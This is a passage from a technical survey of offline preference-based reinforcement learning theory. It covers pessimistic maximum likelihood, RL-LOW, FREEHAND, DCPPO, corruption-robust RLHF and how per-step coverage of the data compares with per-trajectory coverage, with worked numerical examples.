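subject to the linear constraints. The first term is linear in $q$. The second is minus a norm of a linear function plus a constant, and a norm is convex, so the whole objective is concave. Every local maximum is then a global one. The problem is a second-order cone program, like the critic's problem in the actor-critic method of 2021. The policy that takes action $a$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')$ has the occupancy measure $q$, so a policy that ignores the past is enough.

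With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the program has 10,000 variables and 2,000 equations. A search over deterministic policies would have $5^{2000}$ candidates. With infinitely many states, the program would have infinitely many variables, and linear features alone do not make it small.

The learner can still use value iteration. For a fixed parameter $w$, the objective $w^\top(\bar\phi(q)-v)$ is a sum of per-step rewards $w^\top\phi(s,a)$ minus a constant, so backward recursion maximises it exactly. The objective is linear in $q$ and in $w$, and each ranges over a convex, bounded set, so by the minimax theorem the learner can swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over parameters. A solver can then search for the least favourable parameter, running value iteration at each trial value. Several policies may tie at that parameter, as in the coin-flip example, and the learner then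 has to mix them in the right proportions.

### The price of a penalty at every step

A sum of per-step norms would restore backward recursion at the price of a looser lower bound, a trade that Xu and colleagues made in PARTED. To see what it costs here, split the reference vector into one part per step, $v=\sum_hv_h$. Then

$$\|\bar\phi^\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}}\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^H\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]-v_h\big\|_{M^{-1}}\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_\pi\big\|\phi(s_h,a_h)-v_h\big\|_{M^{-1}} .$$

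The first inequality is loose when errors cancel between steps. The second, an application of Jensen's inequality that PEVI also uses, is loose when errors cancel between states.

The first inequality holds with equality if the $H$ vectors all point the same way. If they have equal length and are perpendicular in the geometry of $M^{-1}$, the sum is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. For $H=20$, the bound is then about 4.5 times as large, and offsetting this takes 20 times as many comparisons.

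If the vectors cancel, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose every logged treatment programme has two visits and gives three units of a drug in total, and that dose is one of the features. The dose then cancels out of every trajectory feature difference, so $M$ has only $\lambda$ in that coordinate. A new policy gives two units and then one, while the reference gives one and then two. Their total doses are equal, so the dose contributes nothing to the norm of the summed difference. But the separate visits differ from the reference by $+1$ and $-1$, and each contributes a norm of $1/\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda$ of order $1/n$ as above, this norm grows like $\sqrt n$ while $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The summed penalty for the dose therefore stays at a constant times $B$ however many comparisons the learner has.

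Comparing single actions instead of trajectories does not solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues consider a judge who compares two actions in a state by their optimal future value, $Q^*(s,a)$. If $Q^*$ is linear in the features, logistic regression estimates it directly, and the greedy policy is good when the data cover every feature direction. With poorer coverage, the learner would need a lower bound on $Q^\pi$ for each candidate policy $\pi$, but the comparisons provide confidence bounds only for $Q^*$. Zhu and colleagues describe pessimism in this setting as hard and give no algorithm for it.

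### Exponential rates when one action is clearly best

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate describes the hardest problem for each $n$. Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the problem fixed and let the amount of data grow. They study single-step problems with finitely many states and actions, a unique best action in each state, and rewards of bounded size. Their algorithm, called RL-LOW for "locally optimal weights", has no penalty and works as follows:

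1. For each pair of actions that the data compare in some state, compute the fraction of wins and clip it to the range that bounded rewards allow. Its log-odds estimate the difference in reward.
2. To compare two actions that may never have met, write their feature difference $z$ as a weighted sum $\sum_ju_jx_j$ of feature differences that do occur in the data. Add up the log-odds with the same weights.
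3. Among all possible weights, use those that minimise $\sum_ju_j^2/N_j$, where $N_j$ is the share of the comparisons that pair $j$ received. This sum stands in for the variance of the estimate.
4. In each state, return the action that loses to no other.

Solving the minimisation in step 3 with a Lagrange multiplier gives $u_j=N_j\,x_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, where $\Sigma=\sum_jN_jx_jx_j^\top$ is the average covariance matrix, or its restriction to the directions the data cover. The minimum is $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z=\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2$, so the elliptical norm appears here too, as a measure of variance, although the algorithm never subtracts it.

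Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the gap in reward between action $a$ and the best action $a_s^*$. The difficulty of a problem is

$$\eta=\max_{s,\ a\ne a_s^*}\ \frac{\|\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a_s^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2}{\Delta(s,a)^2}\,.$$

Chen and Tan prove that, for large enough $n$, the expected suboptimality of RL-LOW is at most $e^{-n/(C_1\eta)}$, where the constant $C_1$ depends on the bound on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. For each problem in a broad class, there is a second problem with the same features and comparisons, and with difficulty between $\eta$ and $8\eta$, such that any algorithm's expected suboptimalities on the two sum to at least $e^{-n/(C_2\eta)}$. So no algorithm can improve the exponent's dependence on $\eta$ on all problems.

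Exponential rates are possible because the learner loses nothing from an error in its reward estimate unless the error is large enough to reverse the order of two actions. For example, if two actions' rewards differ by 0.5, the better one wins each direct comparison with probability 0.62. If the learner picks the action with more wins in $n$ comparisons, raising $n$ from 100 to 400 reduces its chance of choosing wrongly from about 0.7 per cent to about one in three million, while a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall only by half.

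The worst-case result still holds because it lets the gap depend on $n$. For two actions with gap $\Delta$, the expected loss behaves like

$$\Delta\,e^{-n\Delta^2/c}$$

for some constant $c$. For a fixed $\Delta$ this falls exponentially. For a fixed $n$, however, it is largest at $\Delta=\sqrt{c/(2n)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{c/(2en)}$, and this maximum shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The hard problems of Zhu and colleagues have gaps of exactly this order. Chen and Tan's exponential bound applies only once $n$ is large enough for the problem at hand, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 100 times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.5. For all $n$, they prove a separate bound for RL-LOW of order $1/\sqrt n$. Pessimistic MLE has a bound that holds with high probability, and converting it to a bound on the expected loss gives the slightly larger order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

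The four-action example is also consistent with these results. Chen and Tan fix the share $N_j$ of each pair as $n$ grows, but in the example the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ has a share of $1/n$. For $n$ above about 100, the difficulty $\eta$ equals $n$, so the exponential bound does not shrink. RL-LOW would make the same mistake as plain maximum likelihood, because it also relies on the single label about the first coordinate.

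The two guarantees therefore suit different datasets. The difficulty $\eta$ is a maximum over all inferior actions, so a single badly covered action can make it large. RL-LOW also requires that the data cover every difference between two actions in the same state, while pessimistic MLE needs good coverage only of the optimal policy. Chen and Tan explain that they did not derive an exponential rate for pessimistic MLE because the probability $\delta$ that its guarantee fails would have to shrink like $e^{-n/\eta}$. The learner can't set $\delta$ that way because $\eta$ depends on the unknown rewards.

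They also extend RL-LOW to several steps with known transitions, though the labels still compare single actions by their immediate reward. The relevant gap is then the difference in value between the best policy and any other policy, which can be very small. If a policy differs from the best one only in a state that occurs with probability 0.01, and its action there is worse by 0.5, the gap is 0.005. The difficulty measure has the square of the gap in its denominator, so it is 10,000 times as large as for the same choice in a state that always occurs.

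## 2023: planning when the dynamics must be learned too

Pessimistic MLE scores a policy by its expected summed features $\bar\phi^\pi$, which depend on the transition probabilities. In most offline problems, these probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from logged transitions. Planning as if the estimates were exact would repeat the greedy policy's mistake. For example, if only two patients received a rare drug and both recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 100 per cent, and a planner that treats this estimate as exact will favour the drug, no matter how pessimistic its reward estimate is.

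Two papers from May 2023 address this problem. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues keep a set of plausible transition models and a set of plausible rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang instead use data on a person's choices at every step, which lets them run PEVI.

### Keeping every reward that fits the comparisons

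Zhan and colleagues call their algorithm FREEHAND. It accepts any class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions, including neural networks. Each candidate $r$ assigns a number between 0 and $R_{\max}$ to a whole trajectory, and this number need not be a sum of per-step rewards. The class must contain the true return function $R$. The data are $n$ independent pairs, with the first trajectory drawn from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$. When the transitions are known, the algorithm has three steps:

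1. Compute the log-likelihood of the labels, $\mathcal L(r)=\sum_i\log\Pr_r(y_i\mid\tau_i,\tau_i')$, and find its maximum over $\mathcal G$.
2. Keep the set $\mathcal R$ of all candidates whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of that maximum.
3. Return the policy with the best worst case over the set, relative to a reference distribution $\mu_{\rm ref}$ over trajectories:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

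Here $J(\pi;r)$ is the value of $\pi$ if $r$ were the true return function. The slack $\zeta$ is a constant times $\log(N_R/\delta)$. The bracketing number $N_R$ measures the size of the class as the number of pairs of upper and lower functions, a distance $1/n$ apart, needed to enclose every candidate's preference probabilities.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons of the same two trajectories, and the judge preferred the first one 62 times. The log-likelihood is highest when the returns differ by 0.49. With $\zeta=2$, the set contains every candidate for which the difference is between 0.08 and 0.91. Unlike the ellipsoid in pessimistic MLE, this set does not require the link constant $\kappa$, because the likelihood already reflects how well these comparisons separate the candidates, although $\kappa$ still appears in the theorem.

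The theorem measures coverage by comparing two errors. Let

$$D_r(\tau,\tau')=\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]$$

be the error that a candidate makes about the difference between two returns. The coverage coefficient of a comparison policy $\pi$ is

$$C_R(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}\big[D_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\big[D_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

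The numerator is the error in the policy's advantage over the reference, and the denominator is the typical error on pairs like those in the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\,\kappa\,C_R(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_R/\delta)}{n}}\,,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ covers return differences up to $R_{\max}$.

The proof first shows that step 2 keeps the true return function. For a fixed wrong candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true function has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The proof extends this to the whole class using the bracketing number. A second lemma shows that the preference probabilities predicted by every remaining candidate match the true ones up to a mean squared error of order $\log(N_R/\delta)/n$. The error in the return difference is at most $\kappa$ times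 the error in the probability, where $\kappa$ is the link constant. The rest of the proof uses the same three-part split as the proof for pessimistic MLE.

If $\mu_{\rm ref}=\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\mu_0$. That ratio can be very large for long trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that a dependence on it is unavoidable.

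### Recovering the linear result

Let the return be $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the summed feature vector, and let the candidates be $w^\top\phi(\tau)$. Then the error on pair $i$ is $(\theta-w)^\top x_i$. Zhan and colleagues note that their proof also works if the denominator of $C_R$ is an average over the actual dataset. With $v$ for the mean summed features under $\mu_{\rm ref}$, and with $\lambda=0$ in the covariance matrix $M$ of pessimistic MLE, the ratio becomes

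$$\frac{(\bar\phi^\pi-v)^\top(\theta-w)}{\|\theta-w\|_M}\ \le\ \|\bar\phi^\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The logarithm of the bracketing number is of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}\,\|\bar\phi^\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}}$. This is the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues with extra logarithms. The elliptical norm therefore appears in the analysis of FREEHAND for linear rewards, although the algorithm never computes it.

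The two results use different values of $\kappa$. Zhan and colleagues bound the returns directly, so differences between returns are at most $R_{\max}$. Zhu and colleagues bound the lengths of the feature and parameter vectors, so their bound on the differences is at least $2R_{\max}$, which roughly squares $\kappa$.

### A second confidence set for the transitions

Learning the transitions requires no labels, and each pair contributes two observations at every step. For each step $h$, the extended version of FREEHAND starts with a class of candidate transition functions, computes the likelihood of the $2n$ logged transitions under each, and keeps the set $\mathcal P_h$ of candidates close to the maximum. It then returns

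$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R,\ P'_h\in\mathcal P_h}\Big(J(\pi;r,P')-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $J(\pi;r,P')$ is the value of $\pi$ if $r$ and $P'$ were true. Coverage for the transitions concerns single steps:

$$C_P(\pi)=\max_h\ \sup_{P'_h}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big\|P'_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)\big\|_1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rm data}\big\|P'_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)\big\|_1^2}}\,.$$

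The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If $N_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes, the guarantee has two separate terms:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\left[\kappa\,C_R(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_R/\delta)}{n}}+HR_{\max}\,C_P(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(HN_P/\delta)}{n}}\right].$$

To derive the second term, Zhan and colleagues replace the true transitions with those of a candidate model one step at a time. Each of the $H$ replacements changes the value of $\pi$ by at most $R_{\max}$ times the expected distance between the two distributions at that step. This argument uses only the upper limit on the return, so it works even when the return is not a sum of rewards. Whole-trajectory coverage therefore matters only for the reward, and $\kappa$ multiplies only the reward term. With $H=10$ and returns between 0 and 10, $\kappa$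 is about 22,000 while $HR_{\max}$ is 100. Unless the coverage or class sizes differ greatly, most of the bound comes from learning the reward.

With known transitions, FREEHAND guarantees, as pessimistic MLE does, that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, since $C_R=0$ for the reference. When the transitions must be learned, the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy is not much worse than the reference. The transition term remains in the bound because the algorithm evaluates the reference on real trajectories but each policy in its least favourable model.

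The guarantee is also better suited to small model classes than to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP with $S$ states, the unknown measures have up to $dS$ coefficients per step, and $\log N_P$ grows accordingly. With infinitely many states, the class has no finite bracketing number unless the learner restricts the measures further. PEVI avoids this problem because it never estimates the measures.

Adding unlabelled trajectories would shrink the transition sets without requiring more human judgement. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this by assuming a second dataset of unlabelled trajectories.

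### Why the joint worst case is hard to compute

Zhan and colleagues describe the final step of FREEHAND as computationally hard in general, even with known transitions. If the return is not a sum of rewards, the best action can depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with $H$. If the candidates are neural networks, the set $\mathcal R$ need not be convex, and a search for the worst candidate can stop at one that is only locally worst.

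Having to learn the transitions adds an obstacle to planning, even when rewards are linear and are assigned to single steps. The worst model must fit the data from all states together, so the worst case in one state depends on what the policy does in another. Suppose a process moves to a left or a right state with probability 1/2 each. In each state, a risky action has succeeded in 60 of 100 logged trials, and a safe action succeeds with a known probability of 0.52. Let the slack be 2.

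| Left | Right | Worst-case success rate |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.52 |
| risky | safe | 0.51 |
| safe | risky | 0.51 |
| risky | risky | 0.53 |

If the policy takes the risky action only in the left state, the worst model can use all the slack there and lower the success probability from 0.60 to 0.50. If the policy takes the risky action in both states, the same slack has to cover both, and neither probability can fall below 0.53 unless the other rises. The best policy therefore takes the risky action in both states. A learner that considered each state separately would compare 0.50 with the safe action's 0.52 and choose the safe action. Backward recursion fails here for the same reason as in pessimistic MLE.

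A separate penalty for each state and action, as in PEVI, would make value iteration possible again, but with a looser bound. To make FREEHAND practical, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty for poor fit and training the policy and the reward against each other by gradient steps.

### Learning from a person's choices

Li, Yang and Wang observe $n$ trajectories of states and actions that one person produced. There are no rewards or comparisons. They assume a dynamic discrete choice model, which economists use for decisions with delayed consequences. John Rust, for example, used such a model in 1987 to explain when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. At each step, the person chooses action $a$ with probability

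$$\pi_{b,h}(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_h(s,a')}}\,.$$

With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model applied to Q-values. The Q-values are those of the person's own imperfect policy,

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi_{b,h}(a\mid s)\,Q_h(s,a).$$

The learner must know $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person cares about the future. A person with $\gamma=0$ considers only the immediate reward. The learner seeks the policy that maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards, and this policy can be better than the person's own.

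The method, called DCPPO, has three stages. In a linear MDP they are:

1. **Choices to Q-values.** At each step $h$, fit $Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ to the observed actions by logistic regression with one outcome per action. The fit also gives estimates $\hat\pi_{b,h}$ and $\hat V_h$.
2. **Q-values to rewards.** The Bellman equation implies that the reward is $Q_h$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected next value. So regress $\hat Q_h(s_h^i,a_h^i)-\gamma\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$ on $\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)$ by ridge regression. The prediction is the estimated reward $\hat r_h(s,a)$.
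3. **Rewards to a policy.** Run PEVI with $\hat r_h$ in place of the observed rewards, and estimate the expected next value by a separate ridge regression.

If the estimated Q-value of an action is 1.5 and the value of the next state is 0.8 on average, then with $\gamma=1$ the estimated reward is 0.7.

Both ridge regressions use the same covariance matrix $\Lambda_h$, so both errors are proportional to the same elliptical norm. With $A$ for the number of actions and $\lambda=1$, the reward error is at most of order

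$$(1+\gamma)\,A\,d\,He^H\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$$

up to logarithms. The error in the expected next value is at most of order $dH\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, as in PEVI. One penalty $\beta\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ with a large enough multiplier covers both. The theorem of Jin, Yang and Wang requires only a valid penalty, wherever the rewards came from, so it applies directly. If the data cover the optimal policy in the sense of their constant $c^\dagger$, the suboptimality is of order

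$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,A\,d^{3/2}H^2e^H}{\sqrt n}\,.$$

This is PEVI's rate times $Ae^H$. With five actions and $H=10$, the extra factor is about 110,000, so guaranteeing the same error takes about 12 billion times as many trajectories. The factor is exponential because Q-values can differ by up to $H$, so the person may choose some actions with probability $e^{-H}$ or less. Estimating the Q-value of such an action means estimating the logarithm of a tiny probability. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method could reduce this factor.

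Part of the multiplier comes from a loose bound in the proof. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the errors that stage 1 leaves in the regression targets. Li and colleagues bound $\|\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}^2$ by $d\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2$, but the factor $d$ is unnecessary, because when a ridge regression is fitted to the errors, its fitted values cannot have a larger norm than the errors. Removing this factor would reduce the reward part of the multiplier by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

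### Why value iteration works with choices

A trajectory of choices gives $H$ observations, and the choice at step $h$ depends on the Q-values at that step. The Bellman equation separates each Q-value into the immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. The learner therefore gets an estimate and an error bound for the reward at each step, which PEVI needs. With trajectory comparisons, only the error in the trajectory's total reward shrinks reliably.

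The choices leave an ambiguity of their own. Adding a number $c_h(s)$ to the Q-values of all actions in state $s$ changes none of the choice probabilities. It does change the reward that stage 2 recovers, by

$$c_h(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[c_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

With $\gamma=1$, these changes cancel along each policy's path except for the constant $c_1(s_1)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With $\gamma<1$, they do not cancel. For example, suppose the first action determines whether the next state is stable or unstable. If every action in the stable state had a reward 0.5 higher, a person with $\gamma=0$ would make the same choices, but the best first action could change.

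Li and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that one known action $a_0$ has $Q_h(s,a_0)=0$ in every state. They say this does not affect the rest of the analysis, but for $\gamma<1$ it adds information that the choices do not contain. Since rewards are nonnegative, for $\gamma>0$ the assumption fits an action such as quitting, which gives no reward and leads only to states where the person expects no further reward.

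They also set $\phi(s,a_0)=0$, which is impossible in a linear MDP because the transition probabilities for $a_0$ would sum to 0 instead of 1. A learner can avoid the contradiction by using $\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a_0)$ in the choice regression and $\phi(s,a)$ in the other two, and the rest of the proof still works.

### Comparisons of single actions

Comparisons of single actions by their optimal future value $Q^*$ also provide information at every step. But Zhu and colleagues could not turn these comparisons into a lower bound for every candidate policy. They left the same problem open for data on a person's observed choices, when those choices follow $Q^*$.

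Zhan and colleagues avoid the need for a lower bound. They fit the advantage $A_h^*(s,a)=Q_h^*(s,a)-V_h^*(s)$ by maximum likelihood and choose the action with the highest estimate, without a penalty. In its place they assume that close decisions are rare. For every action $a$, step $h$ and number $\alpha>0$,

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}\Big(0<Q_h^*(s_h,\pi^*(s_h))-Q_h^*(s_h,a)<\alpha\Big)\ \le\ \Big(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_0}\Big)^{b}$$

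for some constants $\alpha_0,b>0$. The greedy policy chooses a worse action only if the gap is below $\alpha$ or the estimation error is at least $\alpha$. The first has probability of order $\alpha^b$ and the second of order $1/(n\alpha^2)$. Choosing $\alpha$ to balance them gives a suboptimality of order $n^{-b/(b+2)}$. The rate is $n^{-1/3}$ for $b=1$ and the usual $n^{-1/2}$ for $b=2$. If no gap is smaller than some fixed size, it improves to $1/n$.

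The data need to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits, but they must be enough to compare the best action with every alternative in those states. This is why the method does not need pessimism. The link constant is also smaller, because it depends on the range of advantages instead of returns. If one wrong action never lowers the achievable return by more than 1, the constant can be around 5 even when returns reach 10. However, nobody can check the margin condition without knowing $Q^*$, and the judge has to predict how well an optimal policy would do after each action.

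### Reducing the problem to ordinary offline learning

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) return to trajectory comparisons, in a linear MDP with unknown transitions. An attacker may arbitrarily change both the labels and the trajectories in a share $p$ of the pairs. Like FREEHAND, their method keeps a likelihood-based set of reward parameters. It fits the reward to the $1-p$ share of pairs that are most likely under the fit, and widens the set in proportion to $p$.

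Fixing a reward parameter $w$ gives the learner a reward for every step, which leaves an ordinary offline reinforcement learning problem. Mandal and colleagues solve this problem with a version of least-squares value iteration designed for corrupted data, without building a confidence set for the transitions. They repeat this for different $w$ to search for the least favourable parameter. The optimal value is a maximum over occupancy measures of functions linear in $w$, so it is convex in $w$, and gradient steps lead to the minimum.

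When $n$ is large, the remaining error is nearly proportional to $p$ if the feature differences cover every direction, and of order $p^{1/4}$ if they cover only the directions relevant to the comparison policy. Under a different coverage condition, the error is of order $\sqrt p$ if the offline method also returns its policy's mean features. For $p=0.01$, these factors are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, before multipliers that depend on $H$, $d$, $\kappa$ and coverage.

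The strongest of these bounds needs a correction because its coverage assumption can't hold in a linear MDP. Mandal and colleagues use separate reward weights for each step, so the comparisons never cover the directions that add a constant to every reward at one step. A learner could remove these directions first without changing which policy it chooses.

The search can also be very slow. If the offline method returns only values, the learner has to estimate each gradient from random changes to $w$, which takes on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/p^3$ runs, or about three trillion when $H=d=10$ and $p=0.01$. A method that returns the mean features of the best policy needs far fewer runs, because those features are a gradient.

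The algorithm returns the best policy for the average of the parameters it has tried. But several policies can tie at the least favourable parameter, as in pessimistic MLE, so it should instead return a random mixture of the policies found during the search.

### One penalty for the reward and one for each transition

With clean data, PEVI's transition regression can take the place of the robust offline method. Suppose the reward weights are the same at every step, as in pessimistic MLE. For a policy $\pi$ and a parameter $w$, work backwards from step $H$ with

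$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\phi(s,a)^\top(w+\hat u_h)-\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big),$$

where $\hat u_h$ comes from the ridge regression of $\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ on $\phi(s_h,a_h)$, "clip" is PEVI's truncation, and $\hat V_h$ averages $\hat Q_h$ over the actions of $\pi$. The penalty here covers only the transitions. Write $\hat V_1^\pi(w)$ for the result at the starting state. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest score

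$$\min_{\|w-\hat\theta\|_M\le\epsilon}\Big(\hat V_1^\pi(w)-w^\top v\Big),$$

with $w$ limited to parameters that give rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true $\theta$, and $\beta$ is large enough for every such $w$ and every policy that the learner considers. PEVI's proof then shows that $\hat V_1^\pi(w)$ is at most the value of $\pi$ under the reward $w$, and falls short of it by at most twice the expected transition penalties. Combining this with the three-part split for pessimistic MLE gives

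$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\epsilon\,\big\|\bar\phi^{\pi^*}-v\big\|_{M^{-1}}+2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big].$$

The first term is the guarantee of pessimistic MLE, and the second is the guarantee of PEVI, applied here only to the transitions. The matrix $M$ is computed from trajectory feature differences, while $\Lambda_h$ is computed from single steps of all $2n$ trajectories. As in FREEHAND, $\kappa$ affects only the reward term.

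Unlike PARTED, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, this method applies the reward penalty to the whole policy, so it still benefits when errors cancel between steps. The drawback is that value iteration can't find the highest-scoring policy in a single backward pass, though it can evaluate a policy for a fixed $w$.

The drug example from the previous section shows the difference between the two penalties. The new policy gives two units and then one, and the reference gives one and then two. The total dose is the same, so it adds nothing to the reward term. But if few logged patients received two units at the first visit, there is little data on how a patient's condition changes between visits after that dose, so the transition term for the first visit is large.

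## 2023 to 2026: how much data trajectory-level labels require

In the guarantees for unknown transitions, the transition term depends on how well the data cover single steps, but the reward term can depend on how well they cover whole trajectories. Over a long horizon, this difference can determine whether a dataset is usable. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues proved that good coverage of single steps is not enough to learn from comparisons. In 2025, Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough, and in 2026 Ren and Xie worked out how the amount of data required grows with the horizon. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the data collectors chose their actions.

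### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the logged trajectories and $\pi$ the policy that the learner hopes to match. The two coverage coefficients are

$$C_{\rm step}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}{\Pr_\mu(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)},\qquad C_{\rm traj}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\mu(\tau)} .$$

The first is never larger than the second, because the probability of a state and action at step $h$ is a sum over the trajectories that pass through them.

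The second can be exponentially larger. Suppose there is one state, $\pi$ always takes the same action, and the data take that action with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently. Then $C_{\rm step}=C$ and $C_{\rm traj}=C^H$. For $C=2$ and $H=20$, the coefficients are 2 and about one million. (Zhan and colleagues state that such a gap exists for every $C\ge1$, but the data in their printed proof never contain the target trajectory, which makes $C_{\rm traj}$ infinite. Independent choices give exactly $C^H$.)

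The error bound for FREEHAND, their algorithm for comparison data, can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{\rm traj}}$, which is about 1,000 in this example.

### Data that hide which step mattered

Suppose a hospital log contains the records of two doctors. Patients make two visits and look the same at both. One doctor always gives the high dose at both visits, and the other always gives the low dose. Let $\delta_1$ be the change in return from giving the high dose instead of the low one at visit 1, and $\delta_2$ the same for visit 2. Every informative comparison is between a high-high trajectory and a low-low one, so the labels depend only on the sum $\delta_1+\delta_2$.

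If $\delta_1=0.6$ and $\delta_2=-0.4$, the best treatment is high then low. If the values are swapped, it is low then high. The sum is 0.2 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart from any number of comparisons. Whatever it chooses, it loses at least 0.4 in one of the two cases. Yet each dose accounts for half the records at each visit, so $C_{\rm step}$ is at most 2 for every policy.

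If the doctors had instead chosen each dose by a separate coin flip, the log would also contain high-low and low-high treatments. Comparing high-high with low-high would give $\delta_1$, and comparing high-high with high-low would give $\delta_2$.

The elliptical norm of pessimistic MLE registers the difference. Give each visit one feature, equal to 1 for the high dose and 0 for the low dose, and take always-low as the reference. The treatment high-then-low then has the feature difference $(1,0)$. For a large dataset with an equal number of records from each doctor, the average covariance matrices are

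$$M_{\rm same}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\lambda&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\lambda\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\rm independent}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\lambda&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12+\lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the norm of $(1,0)$ is about 7.1 for the first and 1.4 for the second. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the first grows without limit and the second approaches $\sqrt2$. Pessimistic MLE therefore stays valid on the pooled log, but it gives no useful guarantee for the high-then-low treatment.

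The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues uses the opposite case, in which the last two logged actions always differ, so the data determine only $\delta_1-\delta_2$. In one version of the problem, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0 at both steps, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Every logged trajectory contains one A and one B, so its return is 1 in both versions and every label is a fair coin flip. The best policy earns 2 in each version, but any fixed policy's values in the two versions add up to 2, so the learner loses at least 1 in one of them.

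They conclude that for any $C>1$ and $H\ge2$, there are problems with $C_{\rm step}\le C$ on which every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least a constant times $\min\{C-1,1\}$, however large $n$ is. The proof uses per-step rewards, so the result does not depend on the more general trajectory rewards that FREEHAND allows. It does not depend on the comparisons either, because every trajectory in the data has a return of one, and seeing the exact returns would not help the learner. If the reward at each step were recorded, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the optimal policy.

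Their second lower bound is of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ for large $n$, over problems with $C_{\rm traj}\le C$. They interpret it as showing that dependence on per-trajectory coverage is necessary. But in the hard problems in the proof, the data contain trajectories that repeat a single action, and the two coefficients are equal. The bound would be the same with $C_{\rm step}$ in place of $C_{\rm traj}$, so only the first lower bound distinguishes the two coefficients.

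### Why one Markov policy is enough

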